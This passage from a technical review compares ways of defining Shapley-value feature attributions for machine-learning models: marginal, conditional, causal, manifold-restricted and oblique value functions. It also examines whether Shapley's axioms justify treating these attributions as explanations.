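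The other case comes from cancer research, where a biologist wants to find the genes that determine how patients respond to a drug rather than explain the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to select a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. If the Lasso selects the wrong gene from a group, conditional attributions still give some credit to the right one.

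Elastic Net, another form of linear regression, spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Its marginal attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's marginal attributions did, and about as many as the Lasso's conditional attributions. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the estimates needed for the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop.

The Elastic Net result weakens the link between the conditional value function and questions about the data. An analyst chooses both a function to explain and a way of removing features from it, but the slogan treats these as one choice. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) want to explain the process that generated the data, so they replace the trained model with the true average outcome for each set of feature values, but they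 still remove features with the marginal value function.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither value function is right in general, but they recommend the marginal one for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Sarpong and Commey also recommend the marginal one for debugging and for finding out how a model works, but they recommend the conditional one for measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed distribution.

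### Causal Shapley values

A person might also want to know how the prediction would change if the world changed. If summer arrived, the days would get warmer and the bike model's output would rise, even though season isn't one of the model's inputs. The marginal value function leaves out this effect, while the conditional one includes it but would also include a correlation that the season didn't cause.

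Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function for this question:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

The formula looks identical to the one that Janzing and colleagues derived, but Heskes and colleagues do not separate the inputs from the real-world quantities. When they set the season, they mean the actual season, so the temperature changes too. The shared notation has led to confusing names. In the SHAP literature, "interventional" usually means the marginal value function, so Heskes and colleagues call theirs "causal".

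Their value function depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. In the two-feature example, the graph changes only the value of knowing x₂ alone. The value is still 0.5 when nothing is known and 1 whenever x₁ is known.

| Relation between the features | v({2}) | Causal attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
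| Each affects the other | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.2 |

If x₁ is temperature and x₂ is season, x₂ causes x₁, and the causal attributions match the conditional ones. If x₁ is instead the season and x₂ the temperature, the model uses only the season. Changing the temperature does not change the season, so setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, and the causal attributions match the marginal ones. All four rows are compatible with the same data, so an analyst could not determine which row applies from any amount of data on these two features alone.

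Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when a feature takes its explained value but the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change caused by the resulting shift in that distribution. When the season causes the temperature, the temperature's attribution of 0.3 is entirely direct and the season's 0.2 is entirely indirect. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects.

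One test of causal Shapley values used real bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and a model with seven features describing the date and weather. Two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, both had temperatures of about 13°C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The marginal attributions were nearly the same for both days and mainly credited temperature. The causal attributions credited both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

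Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what would be normal, and 13°C is cool for October but warm for December. This is an argument from psychology, and they did not test it on users. They say user studies should check whether causal attributions meet people's needs.

The main drawback is that the method requires causal knowledge. A complete causal graph is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues ask for a partial order that places groups of features before the groups they affect. For the bike data, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. The analyst must also say whether the features within each group are related through a common cause or by affecting each other. The method also requires estimates of conditional distributions. Frye, Feige and Rowat had earlier used causal orderings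 differently, by averaging only over orders in which causes enter before their effects.

### Does conditioning assume causation?

Rozenfeld makes the stronger claim that the conditional value function treats correlation as causation. Suppose there are two features. If x₁ causes x₂, Rozenfeld credits x₁ with v({1}) − v(∅) and x₂ with v({1, 2}) − v({1}). If x₂ causes x₁, the roles are reversed. The average of these two sets of attributions equals the conditional Shapley values. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method is fundamentally flawed because it amounts to assuming a causal link in each direction and averaging the results.

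In the two-feature example, the attributions are (0.5, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0.1, 0.4) if x₂ causes x₁. Their average, (0.3, 0.2), equals the conditional Shapley value because each pair is what the features add in one order of entry, and the Shapley value is by definition the average over the orders. The same equality holds for any two-player game, including a shared taxi fare, so it is not evidence of a causal assumption in the conditional value function.

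The result also depends on using attributions from a single order. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues average over both orders, giving attributions of (0.5, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0.3, 0.2) if x₂ causes x₁. The average of these two attributions is (0.4, 0.1), which differs from the conditional attributions.

A narrower criticism still holds. As Janzing and colleagues had already argued, anyone who reads a conditional attribution as the effect of changing a feature can be badly wrong. But the conditional value function needs no causal assumption when it is read as a statement about prediction. For example, if 90% of summer days are warm, we can use the season to predict warmth whether or not the season causes it.

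Rozenfeld also argues that the marginal method's problems are practical and come from sparse data or from models that extrapolate poorly, and that analysts can often reduce them. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because the conditional method requires extra modelling of how the features are related, while the marginal method depends on how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

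### Practice in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. In a paper first released in February 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues call the marginal value function dominant in both recent research and the most widely used software. They add that Lundberg and co-authors came to favour it in 2020 because of its causal interpretation. The same month, Olsen and Christensen wrote in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* that the conditional version "has become standard". Olsen works at the Norwegian Computing Center, where Aas and colleagues developed shapr.

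Lundberg and Lee's paper contains both the marginal and the conditional version, so a citation to it doesn't identify which one is meant. Olsen and Christensen cite it for the conditional version, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites it for the marginal version, which it calls the most common.

The two versions also differ in the statistical tools available for them. Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's marginal attributions across a population. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) aims to do something similar for the conditional case, and notes that neither shapr nor the xplainfi package provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importances.

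## Can a value function avoid inputs that never occur?

The marginal and baseline value functions can both produce off-manifold inputs, which combine feature values that never, or hardly ever, occur together. For example, the bike model could take the calendar month as an additional input, and the marginal value function could be used to explain its prediction for a day in July. For a coalition that contains the month but not the season, the software keeps "July" and copies the season from other days in the data. Half of the completed inputs then describe a July day in the winter half of the year, which does not exist. The baseline value function produces the same combination if its reference input is a day in January.

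A model's output for such an input may be arbitrary. Training and testing use only cases like those in the data, so neither constrains the output for July in winter. A decision tree that splits only on the month returns its July prediction, a tree that splits only on the season returns its winter prediction, and a linear model adds a July effect to a winter effect. Yeh and colleagues give an example with images, where setting absent pixels to black creates speckled pictures unlike anything in the training data. If a classifier tends to label speckled pictures "dog", this can distort the explanation of its output for a real picture of a dog.

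The two-feature example shows how much can depend on these outputs. Suppose the features always agree, and the model returns 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). Let a be its output for (1, 0) and b its output for (0, 1), neither of which ever occurs. For the input (1, 1), the marginal attributions are

φ₁ = (1 + a − b)/4 and φ₂ = (1 − a + b)/4

The model f(x) = x₁ has a = 1 and b = 0, so its attributions are 0.5 and 0. A model with a = 3 and b = 0 would make the same prediction in every real case, but its attributions would be 1 and −0.5.

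Those who defend the marginal value function on causal grounds accept inputs that never occur, since anyone can enter "winter" with "July" and see what the model returns. But Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can also use a model's responses to such inputs to disguise how it treats real cases.

### Estimating a distribution for every coalition

The conditional value function avoids the problem in principle. In the example above, it gives each feature 0.25 whatever a and b are. But the analyst must estimate a separate distribution for every coalition, and 14 features form 16,384 coalitions.

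*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a simple method that takes the absent features' values from the training inputs closest to the explained input on the known features. Another option replaces the single surrogate model with a separate regression for each coalition S, which predicts f(x) from the features in S alone. This tends to be more accurate, but training thousands of flexible models takes too long.

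In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen tried to remove this bottleneck with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of examples, TabPFN predicts the target for new rows without further training. For each coalition S, they gave it the columns in S, with f's predictions as the target.

They first simulated eight features with a known normal distribution so they could compute the true conditional attributions. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data were even more accurate, helped by a correct assumption, but their accuracy fell notably when the data followed a different distribution.

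The true attributions are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared gap between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over all coalitions and test cases. A better estimator leaves a smaller gap, though even a perfect one leaves some, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. On data about abalone, a shellfish, with eight strongly related features, the average squared gap was 9.14 for a method that assumed independent features, 1.18 for the best earlier method and 1.14 for TabPFN. TabPFN took about four minutes and the earlier method almost 12 hours, but TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU.

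TabPFN did less well when the model being explained was built from trees, whose predictions change in jumps. On the census data with 14 features, it came close to the best tree-based estimator and took three days instead of 35. On wine data, its smallest gap was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests, though Olsen and Christensen describe its losses as marginal. Using TabPFN as a single surrogate, with the absent columns marked as missing, gave some of the worst results in the study.

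These scores, like the earlier tests against "true" attributions, can't help anyone choose between value functions, because the conditional expectation minimises the squared gap by definition.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which Agostino Gnasso released in September 2026, provides confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole population, so an analyst can also see how uncertain the estimates are. In this paper, v(S) measures how closely the conditional expectation given S matches the model's predictions. Gnasso estimates the distribution of the features and samples from it. Squaring averages of a few samples introduces a bias, so Gnasso splits the samples into two independent halves and multiplies the error from one half by the error from the other.

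With 500 simulated cases and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of trials, depending on the feature. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true importance in only 73% and 68% of trials, and more data did not help. Gnasso attributes the low coverage to the standard error, which is too small when one feature nearly determines another, and recommends reporting a joint importance for such features.

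One of Gnasso's simulations compares the two targets on the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, which doesn't use x₂, although x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importances of x₁ and x₂ are 2.72 and 1.28, and the true marginal ones are 4 and 0. The conditional method found x₂ significant in all 60 trials and the marginal method in 5% of them, so each was right about its own target. But the conditional intervals for x₁ and x₂ covered the true values in only 77% and 70% of trials. These intervals are least reliable when features are strongly dependent, which is also when the choice between the two value functions matters most.

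### Axioms for the value function

Yeh and colleagues argue that researchers should derive the value function from axioms too, instead of applying axioms only to the allocation rule. Their axioms concern v(S) as a function of the model f, the data density p, the explained input x and a baseline x′:

- Linearity: a weighted sum of models has the same weighted sum of values, and so does a mixture of data distributions.
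- Symmetry: if f, p, x and x′ treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same value.
- Dummy player: a feature that affects neither f nor p never changes the value.
- Empty coalition: v(∅) depends only on f and p at the baseline. (Yeh and colleagues call this axiom "null player".)
- Efficiency: v(all features) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on how f and p behave at inputs that share x's values for the features in S.
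- Robustness: if a change in f, multiplied by the density, is nowhere larger than ε, then v(S) changes by at most Tε, for some constant T.

They prove that exactly one value function satisfies all seven, and call it the joint baseline value function:

v(S) = f(xₛ, x′ₐ) · p(xₛ, x′ₐ)

This value function is the baseline value function multiplied by the density of the mixed input. If the mixed input never occurs, its density is 0, so the model's output there has no effect.

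The multiplication by p follows from linearity and robustness together. If there are finitely many possible inputs, linearity makes v(S) a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with weights that are linear in p. Robustness lets f change by any amount at an input with zero density without changing v(S), so that input's weight must be zero. A weight that is linear in p and is zero whenever p is zero at that input must be a constant times p at that input.

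A drawback of the robustness axiom is that the attributions can no longer add up to the prediction minus a reference value. The baseline, marginal and conditional value functions all assign f(x) to the full coalition. But if x is a rare input, the axiom allows v to change only slightly even when f(x) changes a lot, so no value function that always assigns f(x) to the full coalition can satisfy it. The efficiency axiom therefore replaces f with f·p in the amount to be shared.

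In the original two-feature example, where the features agree in 90% of cases and f(x) = x₁, take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The coalition {1} has value 1 × 0.05, the full coalition has value 1 × 0.45, and the other two have value 0. The attributions are 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 0.45 although the prediction is 1. The second feature gets almost half of that total, even though the model doesn't use it, because it affects how common each input is.

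Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such attributions explain f·p rather than f. In their example, the features are two independent standard normals and the model is f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density p contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so f·p depends only on x₂. Averaging the joint baseline value function over many baselines then gives x₁, the only feature the model uses, an attribution of 0 for every input.

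Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on US census data to which they had added a bias by sex. They trained a network to predict high incomes, then trained it further to reverse its dependence on sex off the manifold, while leaving more than 99% of its test predictions unchanged. The baseline and marginal attributions for sex fell sharply and became negative, while the joint baseline attribution fell only slightly. The estimated conditional attributions fell by more than half. This seems to contradict Frye and colleagues, who found that conditional attributions barely changed after a similar manipulation.

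Frye and colleagues altered the model, whereas Yeh and colleagues, at least for the surrogate estimator, altered the surrogate itself and kept its prediction error almost the same. Yeh and colleagues' result shows that someone who can tamper with the estimator can change the explanation without much risk of detection, but it doesn't show that exact conditional attributions would have changed as much.

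They also tested the attributions on 50 images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, by removing the pixels with the highest attributions first and measuring how quickly the output fell. The score is the area under the curve of output against pixels removed, so lower is better.

| Value function | Score for f·p | Score for f |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
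| Conditional (surrogate) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline attributions were best at finding pixels that affect f·p, but the ordinary baseline attributions were best at finding pixels that affect the model's output. This supports the objection of Taufiq and colleagues. However, the joint baseline method requires less training time. Yeh and colleagues calculate the density from one classifier that distinguishes real inputs from mixed ones. Training that classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate.

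### Discarding the unrealistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues keep f as the quantity to explain and restrict where the model is run. The analyst chooses a region Z that contains the explained input and represents realistic data, such as all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold. The manifold-restricted value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ), X in Z ]

If setting an input leaves the others unchanged, as Janzing and colleagues assume, this is the marginal value function with the average restricted to inputs in Z. The analyst fills in the absent features from background data, discards every completed input outside Z, and averages the predictions for the rest. This procedure requires a classifier for Z but no conditional distributions.

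The attributions now sum to f(x) minus the average prediction within Z, and they are still linear in f. They are also robust in a more practical sense than the one Yeh and colleagues use. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, every v(S) differs by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z.

Unused features are no longer guaranteed zero credit. In the two-feature example, a density threshold below 0.05 keeps all four inputs, and the attributions are the marginal ones, 0.5 and 0. A threshold between 0.05 and 0.45 keeps only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each feature's value then determines the other's, and the attributions become 0.25 and 0.25. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if Z is a box, meaning that each feature has its own allowed range regardless of the others. But a box that allows July in summer and January in winter must also allow July in winter.

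They defend the loss by pointing out that a model could return 0 everywhere outside Z and still be indistinguishable from f within Z. That model does depend on the "unused" feature if the feature helps determine whether an input lies in Z, so they consider zero credit misleading. This is close to Frye and colleagues' argument for conditional attributions, and a reader who wants to know which features the program itself uses has no more reason to accept it here.

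The attributions also depend on the size of Z. A larger Z brings them closer to the marginal ones and makes them less robust. If Z is so thin that knowing any one feature leaves only completed inputs close to x, then every non-empty coalition has roughly the value f(x). Whichever feature enters first then gets nearly all the credit, so all features get nearly equal shares, as they do when one estimates conditional expectations from exact matches.

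Taufiq and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and used the model f(x) = x₁. They then added 5x₂ to the model's output outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The table gives the share of 500 inputs for which the irrelevant second feature received the larger attribution.

| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | more than 50% |
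| Manifold-restricted | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more than 10% |

They also used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a dataset of US communities. They built classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs, and on two artificial columns correlated with race for other inputs. Manifold-restricted attributions ranked race first for most inputs and never ranked an artificial column first. Marginal, conditional and joint baseline attributions ranked an artificial column first more often than race.

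These conditions favour the method, because in the tests on real data the altered classifiers changed their behaviour at the boundary of the same region Z that the explanation used. An attacker who chose a different boundary could leave some altered outputs inside Z, where the method offers no protection.

Taufiq and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer their formula. Among value functions that average f over some distribution and don't depend on f's behaviour outside Z, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the one that results from setting the features. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. However, other distributions are equally close, because one can reassign the probability of inputs outside Z to inputs inside Z in any proportions without changing the distance.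 The formula spreads this probability in proportion to the existing probabilities, a natural choice that the criterion doesn't require.

### Separating the effects of dependent features

Conditional attributions can also look very different from the model's formula. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, illustrate this with

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

where both features follow standard normal distributions and have correlation r. The conditional attribution of feature 1 is

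φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (r/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1)

and feature 2's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The squares come from prediction. Someone who knows only x₁ expects x₂ to be rx₁, and so expects the product to be rx₁².

The proposed remedy replaces conditional expectations with oblique projections. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain conditions on the data, any model with finite variance splits in exactly one way into a constant, a part for each feature and a part for each larger group of features. Each group's part must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. The value v(S) is then the sum of the parts whose features all belong to S, so v({1}) is the constant plus the part for x₁. The conditional expectation would also include the expected value of the part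 for x₂ given x₁.

*Beyond Shapley Values* gives the resulting attributions for the example as

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and φ₂ = x₂ + x₁x₂/2

These match the formula neatly, but they don't follow from the decomposition unless r = 0. The constant part is the average prediction, which is r because the product x₁x₂ averages r. The attributions share out what remains, so they should add up to f(x) − r, as the conditional ones do. The published ones add up to f(x), so the constant has disappeared. The decomposition also assigns part of the product to each feature alone, namely r(x₁² − 1)/(1 + r²) to x₁ and the equivalent to x₂. Following its rules gives

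φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + r(x₁² − x₂²)/(2(1 + r²)) − r/2

and the same for feature 2 with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The squares are back, though with a smaller coefficient than in the conditional version.

For r = 0.5 and the input (2, 1), the prediction is 5 and the average prediction is 0.5.

| Attribution | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Oblique, as published | 3 | 2 | 5 |
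| Oblique, from the decomposition | 3.35 | 1.15 | 4.5 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 |

For every input and every r, the published attributions equal the baseline attributions computed with both features set to their averages. The marginal attributions differ from these by only r/2 for each feature. If the aim is attributions that match this model's formula, the older value functions already produce them.

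The decomposition itself still gives zero attribution to any feature that f doesn't use, because every part involving that feature is zero. The conditional value function can give such a feature a nonzero attribution. The decomposition also depends only on f's outputs for inputs that occur, unlike the marginal value function.

It can have both because the theorem excludes data in which one group of features fully determines another. The decomposition therefore doesn't exist if the season always matches the temperature, or if one input records the month and another the season. In the two-feature example, it exists as long as the features sometimes disagree. But as they agree closer to 100% of the time, the oblique attribution of feature 1 approaches (1 + a − b)/4, which is the marginal formula from the case where they always agree. The outputs a and b then belong to inputs that do occur, but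 so rarely that the data hardly constrain those outputs.

Another obstacle is estimation, which Il Idrissi and colleagues list as the first challenge for their method because the usual ways of estimating conditional expectations don't carry over to oblique projections. They also note that the decomposition is unique only for a given choice of what each part must be uncorrelated with, and that other choices could lead to other decompositions.

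### Do any requirements single out one value function?

Three requirements that each seem reasonable can't all hold when two features always agree:

- The attributions depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur.
- A feature that the model doesn't use gets zero.
- The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The functions f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ give the same output for every input that occurs, so by the first requirement they have the same attributions. The second requirement makes feature 2's attribution zero because f doesn't use feature 2, and feature 1's attribution zero because g doesn't use feature 1. The attributions then add up to 0, but the third requirement is that they add up to 0.5 for the input (1, 1).

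No proposal therefore satisfies all three requirements for all data. The marginal value function violates the first. The conditional, manifold-restricted and joint baseline value functions all violate the second. The manifold-restricted one also slightly changes the total in the third, and the joint baseline one distributes a different quantity altogether. Oblique projections satisfy all three, but only for data in which no feature determines another.

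A uniqueness theorem can still single out one value function, but its axioms then require one of these sacrifices. The theorems of Yeh and colleagues and of Sundararajan and Najmi both work this way, and both take the baseline as given. Researchers who draw requirements from formal logic add different ones.

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey listed an axiomatic characterisation of on-manifold Shapley attributions as an open question. Any such characterisation would have to allow credit for unused features, change the total to be shared, or exclude data like the month and the season. Sarpong and Commey also ask how to validate the generative models that many on-manifold methods rely on, since usual measures such as likelihood may not show whether a model is good enough for computing attributions.

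## Do Shapley's axioms justify the attributions?

Researchers often defend Shapley attributions by pointing to the axioms. A recent example is *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), which credits them with giving feature attribution a principled notion of fairness and with setting SHAP apart from heuristic methods. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

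1. Explaining a prediction by its features means dividing it fairly among them.
2. A fair division satisfies efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
4. Therefore, the Shapley values are the right explanation.

The uniqueness claim is a theorem, so any weakness in the argument must lie in the other premises or in the step to the conclusion. Fairness has a clear meaning when three students share a taxi, because each would rather pay less. A feature has no interests, so no attribution can treat it unfairly. When the players are features, the axioms need a different defence, which is that they help a reader learn something true about the model. The argument also assumes that someone has already found the right game.

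### Axioms about the game

In *The Explanation Game* (2019), Merrick and Taly state the four axioms in terms of the payoff v, without referring to the model f. In the two-feature example, the conditional value function gives 0.2 to the feature the model doesn't use. The axioms apply only to the game, and the feature isn't a null player in that game, so this breaks none of them.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain that a property of the model f need not carry over to the value function v. How much carries over depends on the axiom. Efficiency carries over in the sense that the attributions add up to the prediction minus v(∅). Additivity also carries over for the baseline, marginal and conditional value functions, because adding two models adds their games.

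Sundararajan and Najmi present a counterexample to additivity under the conditional value function, but they change the set of players between models. They explain the model y² with y as the only player, the model x with x as the only player, and the sum y² + x with both. If both features are players in all three models, y's attribution is 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum, as additivity requires.

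Symmetry guarantees equal attributions for two features that the model uses in the same way only if the data distribution is also symmetric in them. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the features are independent and take the values 0 or 1, and both equal 1 in the explained input. If the first equals 1 in half of all cases and the second in a tenth, their attributions are 0.5 and 0.9 under both the marginal and the conditional value function. The second feature gets the larger attribution because its value is more unusual, even though the model uses both features in the same way.

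Sarpong and Commey record in their taxonomy that TreeSHAP, SHAP's algorithm for tree models, inherits all the Shapley axioms exactly. This is true of the game TreeSHAP solves, but with the path-dependent value function, two trees that make identical predictions can define different games and so get different attributions.

Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude from this, in *Beyond Shapley Values*, that the axioms generally govern only the allocation rule, and that no allocation rule can correct a badly chosen value function. They therefore think the axioms offer little justification when the goal is to explain a model, except for efficiency, which ties the attributions to the quantity under study.

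### What additivity means for a model

The axioms need justification even after v is chosen. Game theorists have doubts about additivity, because the sum of two unrelated games has no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and null player.

The sum of two models does have a meaning. A random forest averages the predictions of its trees, and additivity lets an analyst average the trees' attributions to get the forest's. Additivity doesn't allow this if the trees decide by majority vote, or if a model adds up log-odds and then converts the total to a probability.

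Without additivity, the other axioms would permit an equal split among all features that aren't null. For f(x) = 100x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both features would get 50.5, whereas the Shapley values are 100 and 1. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for attributions to be informative about an additive model.

But they object that Shapley values are just as uninformative about products. If a model multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero, every feature gets f(x)/d. For f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ and the input (10, 1, 0.5), the prediction is 5 and each feature gets 5/3. Yet adding 0.1 to the third feature raises the prediction by 1, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 0.05.

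The equal shares are misleading if the reader wants to know which small change would move the prediction most, but reasonable if the question is what happens when a feature returns to its average, since returning any of the three would bring the product to zero. Symmetry and efficiency force the equal split without additivity, because every coalition except the full one has the value zero.

Li and colleagues make a sharper case against additivity, using two four-player games they found by random search. They rank the players by Shapley value, add them in that order, and sum the coalition's value after each addition. A good ranking puts the valuable players early, which makes the total high.

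| Game | Ranking by Shapley value | Total | Best possible | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 | −23 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 | −29 |
| Sum of the two | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 | −30 |

The Shapley ranking is the best possible in each game, but adding the two sets of Shapley values gives the worst possible ranking for the sum of the games. This example counts against using Shapley values to rank players for this purpose, although neither game comes from a trained model. It matters less to a reader who wants to know how a total is divided among the players.

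### Why split an interaction equally?

The small model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ has a joint term worth 4 for the input (1, 1), and the Shapley value gives each feature half of it. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) describes the idea behind this as balanced contributions, meaning that any two players should gain equally from each other's presence. Feature 1 gets 4 without feature 2 and 6 with it, and feature 2 gets 2 without feature 1 and 4 with it, so both gain 2. Together with efficiency, this principle can replace the other three axioms.

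Splitting a gain equally makes sense when each partner could walk away. An equal split is harder to defend for f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Neither feature alone raises the minimum above 0, so the Shapley value gives each 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from their definition.) Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the second feature. Near the input, small changes affect the output only if they are made to that feature, so this attribution would be more useful to someone trying to raise the output.

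Kumar and colleagues make a related point with Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with splitting the credit. If absent causes count as 0 and the beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature ranks first, consistent with Lipton's argument, but a person explaining the wings would probably leave the mutations out.

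Frye, Feige and Rowat drop symmetry in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), where they say the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. Their method can credit a cause before its effects. Lundberg and Lee had left symmetry off their list because they believed their other properties implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that they don't. Adding features in one fixed order and crediting each with what it adds satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. Yet if the model is a product of three features that are almost always 0 in the data, and all three equal 1 in the input being explained, the last feature gets nearly all the credit.

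### Must the scores add up to the output?

Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the problem, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference between two outputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues go further and head their discussion "Efficiency is all you need". Taken literally, this would allow the entire total to go to a feature that the model ignores, so efficiency alone is too weak.

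The two families of rules they recommend require more than efficiency. One averages contributions over orders of entry with any chosen probabilities, and the other splits each interaction among its members with any chosen weights. If the analyst fixes these in advance, both families also satisfy additivity and give null players nothing, so symmetry is the only one of Shapley's axioms they don't require. Their stronger claim, that the value function matters more than the allocation rule, doesn't depend on efficiency being sufficient.

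Efficiency also means that Shapley attributions explain why the prediction is f(x) rather than v(∅), which is usually the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues draw on a survey by Miller, who found that people explain an event by comparing it with something that didn't happen. In the bike example, the model predicts 0 or 1 every day, so no day has the average prediction of 0.5. Using a real case as the baseline avoids this.

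An attribution can fully account for the difference between a prediction and the average without telling people what to do. Kumar and colleagues give the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with a single feature that follows a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's attribution is 2. This prediction is the model's maximum, so any change in x would lower it, yet a positive attribution for an above-average value might suggest that a higher x would raise it further. With only one feature, efficiency alone determines the attribution, so the other axioms could not have changed it.

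In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about this kind of case. It covers methods that satisfy efficiency and a form of additivity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For model classes as rich as moderately sized neural networks, a user with these methods can't generally do better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the prediction.

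For example, the one-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both go from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 1, so both give the feature an attribution of 1. Near the input, however, f is increasing and g is decreasing. Any rule that infers this direction from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and it doesn't apply to linear ones. Bilodeau and colleagues also found poor average results in experiments on eight standard datasets. They blame the requirement that attributions sum to a fixed total, and the dependence on a baseline that may be far from the input. For a well-defined question about nearby inputs, they recommend running the model many times on those inputs. These results are evidence that efficiency isn't enough to make an explanation good, though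 the attributions still correctly divide f(x) − v(∅).

Some researchers drop the efficiency axiom. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) keeps the other three, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps only linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that efficiency and zero credit for unused features are too restrictive together, because they completely determine the attributions of any model that uses only one feature.

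Their alternative chooses attributions for very simple models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and adds up these models to approximate any continuous model. In their two-feature illustration, a feature's attribution is the average output when its own value is fixed and the other feature varies uniformly between 0 and 1. For f(x) = x₁, the first feature gets x₁ and the second, which the model doesn't use, gets 0.5 whatever its value. Baseline Shapley values would give the second feature 0, so they are more useful to a reader who takes attributions as evidence of what the model uses.

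### Fair shares and useful features

People also use attributions to evaluate models. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These findings concern how people understand and use SHAP, not its mathematics, but a guarantee of fairness may encourage the excessive trust that Kaur and colleagues observed.

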